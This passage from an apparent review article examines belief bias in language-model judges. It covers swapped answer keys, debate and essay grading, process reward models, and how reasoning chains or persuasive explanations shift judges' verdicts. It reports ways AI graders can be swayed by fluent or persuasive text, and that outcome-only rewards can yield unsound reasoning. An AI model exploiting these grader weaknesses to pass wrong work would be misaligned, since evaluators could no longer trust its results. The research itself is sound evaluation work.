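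The table shows how often each model declined to take a side on questions that science hasn't settled, such as whether there are parallel universes. A model acting as a judge declines by declaring a tie or giving both texts the same score.

| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two texts | Scoring each text | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 0% | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 2% | 18% | 27% |
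| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 0% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 0% | 28% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 11% | 28% | 42% |

A model that calls a question debatable will nearly always pick a winner when it compares two texts about it. This may reflect a hidden opinion, or one text may just be better written. The examples that Radharapu and colleagues give point more strongly to a hidden opinion. When the scientific evidence was mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, the judges tended to side with "no". A judge with that tendency would judge a surprising positive result harshly.

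They also measured how often each judge declared a tie, and found that this rate depended on the judge and hardly at all on which models were debating. They report this as judges keeping their initial stance whoever the debaters are, but a judge could declare ties at a constant rate while changing its mind about who won.

Two results from Radharapu and colleagues are evidence against a strong belief bias. When judges scored the texts one at a time, the two sides differed by an average of only 1.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that difference must be random variation, because the calculation ignores which side scored higher. The researchers also read the judges' comments and concluded that the quality of the reasoning and presentation mattered more than the side taken.

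GPT-4o scored one-word answers, such as "yes" or "no", very low whichever side they took, whereas the judges in the persuasion study often scored bare assertions highly if they agreed with them. Perhaps a judge inflates the score of an unsupported claim only when it has a firm belief about the issue. But the prompts also differed. GPT-4o was asked to consider helpfulness and depth, and a one-word answer has no depth whatever its content.

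### Better arguments for the other side

In one study, a judge preferred arguments that went against the beliefs of the models that wrote them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then debated these questions, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one.

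Carro and colleagues then showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments on the same question. One model had written both arguments in each pair, one for the view it held and one against. The researchers didn't tell GPT-5-chat which model had written them or what view that model held. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument against the writer's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort, as lying does for people, and so leads to more elaborate arguments. They add that this may not apply to models.

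The beliefs in this experiment are the writer's, so the result counts against belief bias in the judge, GPT-5-chat, only if it shared them. It probably did on many questions, because some were easy moral cases on which models tend to agree. Where it did, GPT-5-chat would have favored arguments for conclusions it rejected, the reverse of what Zahraei and colleagues found. But Carro and colleagues didn't measure the judge's own views, and they list the influence of those views as an open question.

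A different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates themselves, and the results were different. Models won more often when they defended what they believed. Haiku also tended to choose the same side of a question, whoever was arguing for it. Its verdicts agreed in 86% of cases when the debaters spoke in turn, in 85% when they argued simultaneously, and in 78% when a single model argued its case and answered Haiku's questions. Coin flips would have agreed in about 61%, 58% and 64% of cases, respectively.

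Carro and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role. It could equally mean that one side of each question had better arguments, which is likely for the easier moral cases. Recording Haiku's view of each question before the debate would help distinguish these explanations, especially on questions where its view differed from the debaters'.

The two judges also had different tasks. Haiku had to decide which side was right, so its own beliefs were relevant, while GPT-5-chat compared arguments on one defined quality at a time. A judge's beliefs may affect its verdict less when the question is narrow, or GPT-5-chat may be a less biased judge. Giving both models both tasks, with the same arguments, would distinguish between these explanations.

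## Do model judges follow an answer key they believe is wrong?

Marking down an essay for its conclusion is often defensible, because arguments for false conclusions tend to be weak. That defense doesn't apply when a judge grades with an answer key, because it only has to compare the answer with the key. The grading prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for such judges, tells the model not to check the answer for itself and to refer only to the reference answer.

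### The swapped-key test

Lee and colleagues tested what 13 model judges do when the answer key contradicts their beliefs. They took about 3,450 questions from four datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science), and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). They then replaced each correct key with a wrong one in two ways.

A random swap replaces the correct answer with the answer to another question in the same dataset, of the same type, such as a person or a number. A plausible swap replaces it with a mistake that someone might make, written by GPT-5. For the best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the correct key was Gianluigi Buffon. The random swap was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The researchers kept only the wrong keys that the judges considered wrong.

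Each question also came with two answers to grade, one matching the original key and one matching the new key. Crossing keys with answers gives four cases, as in this example about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*:

| Key | Answer | Right verdict | Verdict if the judge ignores the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | Incorrect |
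| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Correct |

As with syllogisms, judging by belief and judging by the key lead to the same verdict in half of the cases and opposite verdicts in the other half. When prompted to reason first, GPT-4o got the third case wrong. It wrote that the answer matched the name in the key but that the correct answer should be Shere Khan, and it marked the answer incorrect.

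Let $A_{original}$ be a judge's accuracy with the original keys and $A_{swapped}$ its accuracy with the new ones, each averaged over matching and non-matching answers. Lee and colleagues measure the effect of belief by the accuracy gap,

$$\text{gap} = A_{original} - A_{swapped}$$

A judge that always follows the key has a gap of 0, and one that always ignores it has a gap of 100 points. A judge that rejects every answer whenever the key looks wrong scores 50% with swapped keys, so a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean the judge is guessing.

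### Rejecting answers that match the key

These are the results for four judges on science questions with random swaps, in percent. The last two columns break down the accuracy with swapped keys.

| Judge | Original keys | Swapped keys | Matching answers accepted | Non-matching answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
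| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

(The two figures for the thinking version average 84.5, slightly less than the reported 85.2.)

GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched the swapped key. These are false rejections, because the key defines what counts as correct here. The nine other judges that answered without reasoning first had the same problem. On average, the ten judges accepted only 26% of the matching answers.

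The three judges that reason before they reply accepted 93% to 99% of the answers that matched the key. Most of their errors were accepting true answers that contradicted the key. The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B accepted 76% of these answers. It seems to accept an answer that agrees with either the key or its own belief. A judge like that would rarely reject a surprising answer that the key supports, but it would also accept a familiar wrong answer.

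### Is belief the cause?

Judges might do badly with swapped keys for reasons unrelated to belief, such as difficulty following the instructions. To check this, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions and selected those where its own answer disagreed with the original key. They then used the judge's answer as the new key. On NQ-Open, the gap nearly disappeared, so swapping the key hardly affects the judge's performance if it believes the new one.

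Two other comparisons suggest that the judges' beliefs cause the gap. The gap was larger when the swapped key was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. One swapped key had Dwayne Johnson playing the Elephant Man. A judge can confidently rule that out, but it may know too little about an obscure person to do the same. On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, perhaps because judges hold firmer beliefs about permanent facts.

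But judges don't always override a key they disagree with. In the test with the judges' own answers, the *original* key contradicted the judge's answer. If judges overrode every key they disagreed with, they would have done worse with the original keys than with their own answers as keys, but they did about equally well with both. Many of the disagreements may have been mild. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" to a question about the separation of church and state where the key had "separationism". Judges may also have been unsure of the answers they got wrong.

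### When the key is right and the judge is wrong

In nearly all of the swapped-key test, the judges' beliefs were right and the new keys were wrong. Correct but counterintuitive answers are at risk in the reverse case, when the judge is mistaken. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on that case. The researchers had people label 1,200 model responses to maths, reasoning and finance questions as correct or incorrect, then compared five judges' verdicts with those labels. They also knew which questions each judge had itself answered wrongly.

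Agreement is reported as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On questions that a judge had answered wrongly, its kappa was between 0.07 and 0.26 without a key and between 0.55 and 0.72 with a correct key written by a person. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.21 to 0.67, which is higher than its 0.59 on questions it had answered correctly. A correct key therefore largely made up for the judge's own mistakes.

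This is encouraging, but these keys contained a full worked solution, so a judge could see why its answer was wrong. It couldn't do that with a key that gave only a name. Making an error in a calculation is also different from firmly believing that the right answer is false.

When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses to questions it had answered wrongly, using its own answer as the key lowered its kappa from 0.28 (with no key) to 0.14, while a correct key raised it to 0.80. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly reports that judges were less accurate on questions they had answered wrongly.

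Krumdick and colleagues also tried keys that people had edited to contain a subtle mistake. On questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with the correct keys, 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with the subtly wrong ones. The judges mostly followed the wrong keys and marked correct responses as wrong. In rare cases, they detected the mistake and overruled the key.

These judges followed the key, as Lee and colleagues want a judge to do, and so marked correct responses wrong. Real keys do contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers for maths and reasoning in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. Following the key is the right standard for measuring whether a judge's beliefs interfere with comparing a response to the key, but it doesn't guarantee correct grades.

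### Instructions and written reasoning

The main prompt in the swapped-key test came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of factual questions. It includes explanations and examples of the grades "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", but no instructions for when the key seems wrong. When Lee and colleagues added an instruction to use only the key and ignore outside knowledge, GPT-4o's gap on random swaps, averaged over the four datasets, fell from 36 to 24 points. Unclear instructions may therefore explain about a third of the gap. Another prompt from earlier research produced a much larger gap of 74 points on science questions.

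Adding examples of correct grading with swapped keys barely helped with random swaps, and it slightly widened the gap for plausible ones. Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict had mixed effects. This table shows its gap in points:

| Dataset | Random swap, no reasoning | Random swap, reasoning | Plausible swap, no reasoning | Plausible swap, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 | 40.3 | 13.0 | 8.1 |
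| SciQ | 48.7 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| PopQA | 27.1 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 | 35.0 | 8.4 | 2.1 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps in every dataset. For random swaps, it widened the gap in three of the four, most on science questions. A gap of 66.2 points means GPT-4o scored at most 33.8% with swapped keys, which is worse than rejecting everything. To score that low, it must have accepted at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted the key, compared with 14.5% when it didn't reason.

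Lee and colleagues examined 50 cases where reasoning had changed GPT-4o's verdict from right to wrong. In all 50, the model cited its own knowledge against the key. The researchers chose only cases that had gone wrong, so the sample doesn't show how often reasoning causes such errors. Reasoning seems to have let the model recall the true answer, and an absurd key is easy to dismiss once the true answer is written out. Taking the majority verdict from several rounds of reasoning left the gap on science questions almost unchanged, at 65.4 points.

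Reasoning made GPT-4o worse on these questions, yet the models trained to reason did much better than the others. One possible reason is length, since the prompt limited GPT-4o to five bullet points. A model that reasons at greater length has room to recall the true answer and then return to the instructions. Training may also matter, because the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B is a separately trained model. Comparing one reasoning model at several lengths of reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

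### Do stronger models follow the key?

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at following the key. This fairly describes models that answer immediately. On science questions with random swaps, from the smallest model to the largest, the gap fell from 48 to 41 points in the Llama 3.1 family but rose from 42 to 58 in Qwen-2.5 and from 44 to 49 in Qwen-3.

The thinking versions of Qwen-3 don't fit the conclusion, because their gap fell from 40 points at 4 billion parameters to 14 at 30 billion. GPT-5 doesn't fit it either, since its gap was below 3 points on all four datasets with both kinds of swap. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, so it's unclear whether size, training or reasoning made the difference. Still, GPT-5's result shows that a model that can give the true answer can also follow a key that contradicts it nearly every time.

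Sun, Bai and Dredze warn in *Task Matters* (2025) that the problem may instead grow in the most advanced models. They tested a judge directly by having GPT-4o grade just 50 answers, with instructions not to fact-check and to assume that the key was correct. Agreement (kappa) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 between the people themselves. With so few answers, a handful of verdicts could account for the difference.

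One disagreement was over whether you can treat a toothache at home, for which the key was "yes". The answer matched the key but recommended polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil. GPT-4o went against its instructions and marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

The warning about advanced models comes from a different test, in which GPT-5.2 answered multiple-choice questions about passages and was told to rely only on the passage. It was about 31 points less accurate when the passage contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with them. This resembles a judge overriding an answer key. Sun, Bai and Dredze call this gap the largest of any model they tested, but Qwen2.5-14B has a gap of about 46 points in their detailed results. The results therefore don't show that the problem grows as models improve.

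GPT-5.2's accuracy fell most when it was prompted to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, from 89% with passages that agreed with its beliefs to 34% with passages that plausibly contradicted them. Sun, Bai and Dredze treat this as a warning about judges, but the model relied too much on the provided text, which is the opposite of the error a judge makes when it overrides an answer key.

Even so, the 31-point gap is a reason not to assume that GPT-5's success will carry over to harder grading. When the answer and the key contain the same name, a judge can match them without checking whether the key is true. Answering a question about a passage and grading a long answer against a long key both require interpretation, which gives belief more chances to interfere. Zahraei and colleagues' fact-checking test, in which smaller models often overrode an authoritative document, also required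 interpretation.

### Absurd keys and surprising truths

The key for the question about Mowgli's enemy is Bing Russell, an actor rather than a character in the story, so a judge could reasonably suspect that someone had pasted in the wrong key. A true answer that surprises people is usually still the right kind of answer. For example, many people are surprised that a day on Venus lasts longer than its year, but few would mistake this for a data error.

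Random swaps probably exaggerate the danger to such answers, especially in science. PopQA has mostly "who" questions, so a random swap still names a person, and the gaps there are smaller. The answer to a science question can be almost any term, so one swapped in from another question often makes no sense.

Plausible swaps are closer to realistic disagreements, and judges handled them much better than random swaps. On science questions, the gap averaged 13 points across the 13 judges, compared with 41 for random swaps. The judges accepted 88% of answers that matched a plausible wrong key. GPT-4o did worst, rejecting about 40% of such answers.

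But plausible swaps may understate the danger, because GPT-5 chose them to sound reasonable. A counterintuitive truth sounds less reasonable than those swaps but more reasonable than Bing Russell, so the effect probably lies between the two results. A direct test would use true but surprising keys that the judges don't know, such as scientific findings published after their training ended.

Outdated knowledge is a common reason for a judge to disagree with a correct key. For example, a judge may remember an old count of Saturn's moons while the key has the latest one. Results on FreshQA suggest that judges usually accept the key on facts that change often. They may be less likely to accept it when it reflects new research that overturned a seemingly permanent fact, as many correct but counterintuitive answers do.

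Open conflicts between judge and key may be rare in ordinary use. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error, in which the judge ignored the key and relied on its own knowledge. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key named an actor from the 2003 film. The judge accepted an answer that said the boy and girl have no names in the story. That answer was a reasonable reading of a vague question, so the key was arguably more at fault than the judge.

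Judges from late 2025 and 2026 can also rely too much on the information they receive. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of an old standard and its replacement. In some conditions, they also received a record of replacements that was missing some entries and so listed some replaced standards as still in force.

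There were 24 outdated citations that the record missed. This is how many of them each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | With the record labelled as unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |

This shows that judges can give up a conclusion they would otherwise have reached because a plausible record points the other way. The label also mattered a great deal, which suggests that whether a judge defers depends partly on how reliable the information appears. But this isn't a test of belief bias, because the record didn't necessarily contradict anything the judges knew from training.

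In another trial, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, but the other two judges rarely or never did. Gemini could apparently detect many of the conflicts, but it passed the answers when the reply format gave it no way to report them.

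## Does the bias distort the grading of reasoning chains and proofs?

An answer key gives the correct final answer but doesn't show whether the steps leading to it make sense. A judge that grades reasoning chains has to check those steps, and its beliefs about the answer can bias its assessment of them.

The judge may pass bad reasoning because the answer is right, or fail good reasoning because the answer seems wrong. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is nonsense. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, and a judge that found this absurd might look for mistakes in a sound calculation. Both cases correspond to the conflict cells of the syllogism test, except that the judge is given a page of working instead of two premises.

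Most of the evidence concerns bad reasoning with right answers. Three experiments come closest to testing how a judge's beliefs affect its grading. Sun and colleagues changed how a model represented the final answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges the reasoning behind an answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation given with an answer. None of the three varies how believable a correct answer is, so their evidence concerns related effects rather than belief bias itself.

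A judge might pass the 16/64 solution for several reasons. It may already believe that 16/64 is 1/4 and skip checking the steps, which would be belief bias. The steps may read so smoothly that they seem right. Or the judge may solve the problem itself, get 1/4, and check only that the two answers match.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution, not just the final answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematics solutions labelled with the first wrong step. When the answer was right but the steps were flawed, the open models caught the error less than half the time. The only exceptions were two models the researchers had trained themselves.

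Those models are old by now, but *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that newer ones still often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. *EngTrace* (2025) found a similar weakness in engineering problems, where two automated checks together caught fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers. One of the checks only covers arithmetic, so belief can't explain what it missed.

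These detection rates don't show that the right answer caused the misses, because an error that leaves the answer right may be harder to spot than one that makes it wrong. A fair test would keep the flawed steps the same and change only the answer. Sun and colleagues came close to this by replacing the activations of the right answer, which flipped most of the verdicts.

Training can also make judges lenient for reasons unrelated to belief bias. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* points out that even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious mistake. Correct steps can therefore outnumber incorrect ones in the training data, and a model trained on that data will tend to approve steps.

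Some training methods teach the judge to rely on the final answer when rating steps. Monte Carlo estimation, for example, automatically rates a step by how often attempts to continue from it reach the right answer, so a bad step that happens to lead to right answers gets a good rating. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a model trained on such labels was good at picking solutions with right answers but poor at finding flawed steps. Testing it only on picking solutions would have overstated its ability to judge reasoning.

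*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing examples to train a judge. Each example was a written check of a solution. The first method kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched human labels. The second kept it if its verdict on the last step matched whether the final answer was right, so a check that approved a string of bad steps would be kept as long as the answer was correct. The second method produced about 128,000 examples and the first about 65,000, but the judge trained on the larger set was substantially worse at guiding another model to right answers.

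All this would matter less if right answers nearly always came from good reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks and rewarded it only for its final answers. To test its written reasoning, they deleted the answer from it and asked a second model to work out the answer, with and without seeing the question. If the reasoning is complete, seeing the question should not help.

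By this measure, the reasoning got worse on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a task about rearranging matrices, the model gave more right answers while its steps shrank to a vague plan. These results show that a right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound, at least in models trained this way. We can't tell from them how often right answers come with false steps, because vague steps aren't necessarily false.

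### Solving the problem instead of checking the steps

Sun and colleagues also studied what judges write while they grade. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 to sort the judges' reasoning into two approaches. In step tracing, the judge follows the solution line by line. In independent solving, it works out its own answer and then compares it with the solution's.

When a solution reached the right answer through flawed steps, judges often solved the problem themselves and confirmed the answer. They then approved the flawed steps without examining them, or made up reasons for accepting them. This behavior disappeared when the answer was wrong. This pattern looks much like selective processing in people.

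But a judge that has just solved the problem is relying on good evidence that the answer is right, not on a prior belief. Its mistake is to treat that as evidence about the steps. Prior belief and calculation are hard to separate in mathematics, since a capable judge finds a right answer believable partly because it can derive it. Replacing the activations doesn't separate them either, because a wrong answer would conflict with both what the model expected and what it had calculated.

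*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. In a comparison of 12 models, the more a solver's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong ones the judge accepted. The judge may favor familiar reasoning, as people do. Or similar models may make the same mistakes, so the judge misses an error it would have made itself.

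The results of Tu and colleagues are evidence against the idea that a model especially favors its own work. After seeing the reasoning, Qwen3-8B approved 61.7% of its own answers to a set of factual questions, and the larger Qwen3-14B approved 62.6% of the same answers. But the two models belong to the same family, so they may miss the same errors.

Solving the problem can also interfere with grading. Khalifa and colleagues found that general reasoning models sometimes solved the problem from scratch and never gave a verdict in the required form. Others kept rechecking until they reached the length limit. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the accurate checks were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many of the inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

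### Does seeing the reasoning help the judge?

Tu and colleagues asked ten judges whether answers from Qwen3-8B were correct, first showing only the answer and then the answer with its reasoning. The questions included 500 from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions such as when Toyota first came to the United States. Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of these 500 correctly.

Seeing the reasoning made the weaker judges far more lenient. Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 57.8% to 88.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter, and its pass rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%.

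The published error figures are shares of all answers, which makes false rejections look rare because there were few right answers to reject. Without the reasoning, Claude's errors were 22.0% false acceptances and 2.2% false rejections. As shares of the wrong and right answers, these become

$$\frac{22.0}{100 - 23.2} \approx 29\%, \qquad \frac{2.2}{23.2} \approx 9\%$$

This table gives the converted rates for four judges, with discriminability calculated from them.

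| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | With reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | With reasoning | $d'$: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% | 1.88 | 1.59 |

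Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning to assess answers better. Claude's overall accuracy did rise, from 75.8% to 84.0%. But most of the answers were wrong, so any judge that became stricter would have gained. If half the answers had been right, the same error rates would have taken Claude's accuracy from 81% down to 74%. None of the four judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. (The small drops in $d'$ for the three stronger judges could be chance, as there were only 116 right answers.)

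The jump in Claude's false rejections from 9% to 44% is alarming for anyone with a correct answer that a judge might doubt, but some of those rejections may mean only that Claude had doubts. The prompt told judges to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, with no room to reason. On grade-school mathematics problems, which Claude can surely solve, it failed to say "certain" for about a third of the right answers before seeing any reasoning.

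Claude's figures also vary oddly with the model that wrote the answers. Claude rejected 64% of Qwen3-14B's right answers without seeing any reasoning and 70% after seeing it. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 71% and 79%. Both rates rose, but the large jump occurred only with Qwen3-8B's answers. A difference in set-up may partly explain this.

The reasoning itself may explain some of the strictness. In the Toyota example, Qwen3-8B answered 1958 when the correct year was 1957. It mentioned in its reasoning that some sources might say 1957, which gives an attentive judge a reason to doubt the answer. Considering alternatives in a chain could make a right answer look doubtful in the same way.

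Better-written chains had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, seeing its reasoning made every judge tested more lenient on Natural Questions. GPT-4o accepted 87% of the wrong answers instead of 17%, and Claude accepted 63% instead of 12%. Claude also rejected more of the right answers, 22% instead of 8%, so it was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones ($d'$ fell from 2.6 to 0.4).

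This is close to the reverse of belief bias. Claude had doubted most of those wrong answers on its own, but reading the arguments for them removed its doubts. A judge that kept its initial beliefs regardless of the argument would have done better here.

### Smooth and clumsy reasoning

To find out what in the reasoning sways judges, Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant facts into Qwen3-8B's chains, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The facts were true, and the answer and the original reasoning stayed the same. Only the flow suffered. These are the pass rates with four facts added at the beginning or at the end:

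| Judge | Original reasoning | Facts at the beginning | Facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

In this set of questions, 44.8% of the answers were right. When the facts came at the beginning, GPT-4o must therefore have rejected at least 59% of the right answers, and DeepSeek-V3.1 nearly all of them. The inserted facts gave no new evidence against the answers. Making those facts false usually lowered pass rates further, but adding more falsehoods made no consistent difference.

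This is the clearest evidence that judges respond to how reasoning reads, independently of its conclusion. It may overstate the effect of ordinary clumsy writing, since a sudden remark about the number of bones in the human body is a reasonable sign of faulty reasoning. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that much less intrusive text, phrases that imitate reflection such as "wait, let me think", also changed judges' verdicts.

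Judges can be too lenient even when there is no fluent text to sway the verdict. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), models checked the work of computer agents from screenshots and records of the agents' actions, without seeing anything the agents wrote, and still tended to approve it. One judge approved an answer that nothing in the record supported. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) traces part of this leniency to the judge's activations, which already show a tendency to accept or reject a step just before the judge starts the paragraph that checks that step. So some of what looks like a response to belief or to good prose may be a general tendency to approve.

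### Explanations for answers about images

Cai and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation. In their benchmark, JUPE, judges decide whether an answer to a question about an image is correct. The images include charts, medical scans and pictures that models tend to misread. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. Fourteen judges from five model families saw each answer alone and with different explanations of 80 to 100 words.

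Some explanations were plain justifications written for the given answer, and some were the step-by-step reasoning that had produced it. Others used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts. As controls, Cai and colleagues used an empty explanation that sounded thoughtful but mentioned nothing specific, and a mismatched explanation taken from another question. These are the averages over the 14 judges:

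| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Adding an ordinary explanation lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 to 13.8 percentage points, and for right answers by nearly as much. Their signal-detection criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 for plain justifications and 0.45 for step-by-step reasoning, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability) didn't clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would barely notice the shift.

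The controls help to explain why. An empty explanation made judges slightly stricter, and mismatched explanations led them to reject more than half of the right answers, much as irrelevant facts did in the experiment by Tu and colleagues. An explanation therefore has to support the particular answer to make judges more lenient. Persuasive language added nothing on average, and across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric was unrelated to the size of the effect.

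Cai and colleagues call this "plausibility capture", but the plausibility is that of the explanation. The answer is the same in every condition, so the judge's prior belief about it can't explain the change. The explanation may well cause the judge to believe the answer, however.

Explanations influenced judges most when the judges had the least to check them against. When Cai and colleagues gave 11 of the judges blank images, a plain justification lowered their rejection of wrong answers by 23 points, compared with 17 when the same judges had the real images. Being able to solve the problem seems to protect a judge partly. On 70 easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations for wrong answers lowered rejection only from 84% to about 77%.

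Two judges didn't become more lenient when shown explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. An empty explanation moved its criterion by about the same amount, so the content of the explanations apparently had little effect on it. Slightly more reasoning may have helped this model, because Cai and colleagues set every judge to its lowest reasoning level, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and none for the GPT models. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, and it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though explanations made it slightly more lenient on a second set of images.

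Explanations may raise the ratings of wrong answers more when the explanation and the answer are merged into a single response, as in most real grading. When Cai and colleagues tested six open models this way, plain explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 23 points out of 100, compared with 14 when the two were separate. Asking these judges to reason before giving a verdict reduced the increase only to 11.5 points, and it raised their ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation.

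### What instructions can do

Cai and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the prompt. They tested five such sentences on ten judges, with persuasive explanations:

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added sentence | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
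| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Cai and colleagues report the two best results as improvements of 25% and 13%, but these percentages are relative to a low starting point. Asking judges to be cautious recovered 6 of the 16 points lost because of the explanations, and asking them to answer the question first recovered 3.

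Both sentences also led judges to reject more right answers. The average rates imply a $d'$ of just over 0.5 with or without an explanation, and with or without either sentence. The instructions seem to move the criterion part of the way back without making the judge better at telling wrong answers from right ones. When asked to be cautious, Gemma 3 12B rejected 48% of wrong answers, up from 26%, but it also rejected 25% of right ones, up from 10%.

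The instruction to answer first wasn't properly tested, because the same prompt told judges to output only a letter from A to D, leaving them nowhere to write their own answer. Even if judges could answer first, it might not help them grade reasoning chains. The judges that Sun and colleagues studied did solve the problem, but then relied on their solution to approve flawed steps.

### Which experiment isolates which cause

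| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, replaced activations | Flawed steps | The model's representation of the answer | Response to the answer, whether from belief or from the judge's own solution |
| Tu and colleagues, inserted facts | Answer and original reasoning | The flow of the text | Fluency |
| Cai and colleagues | Image and answer | The explanation | Support for the particular answer |
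| *When Does Verification Pay Off?* | Nothing directly | Which models solve and judge | A link with the judge's own solutions, but not its cause |

An experiment that isolates the effect of belief is still missing. It would need to pair reasoning of equal quality with answers that the judge rates as likely or unlikely but can't work out. Famous surprising results, such as the birthday problem, are unsuitable because models can already recall the answers.

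### Sound reasoning with a surprising answer

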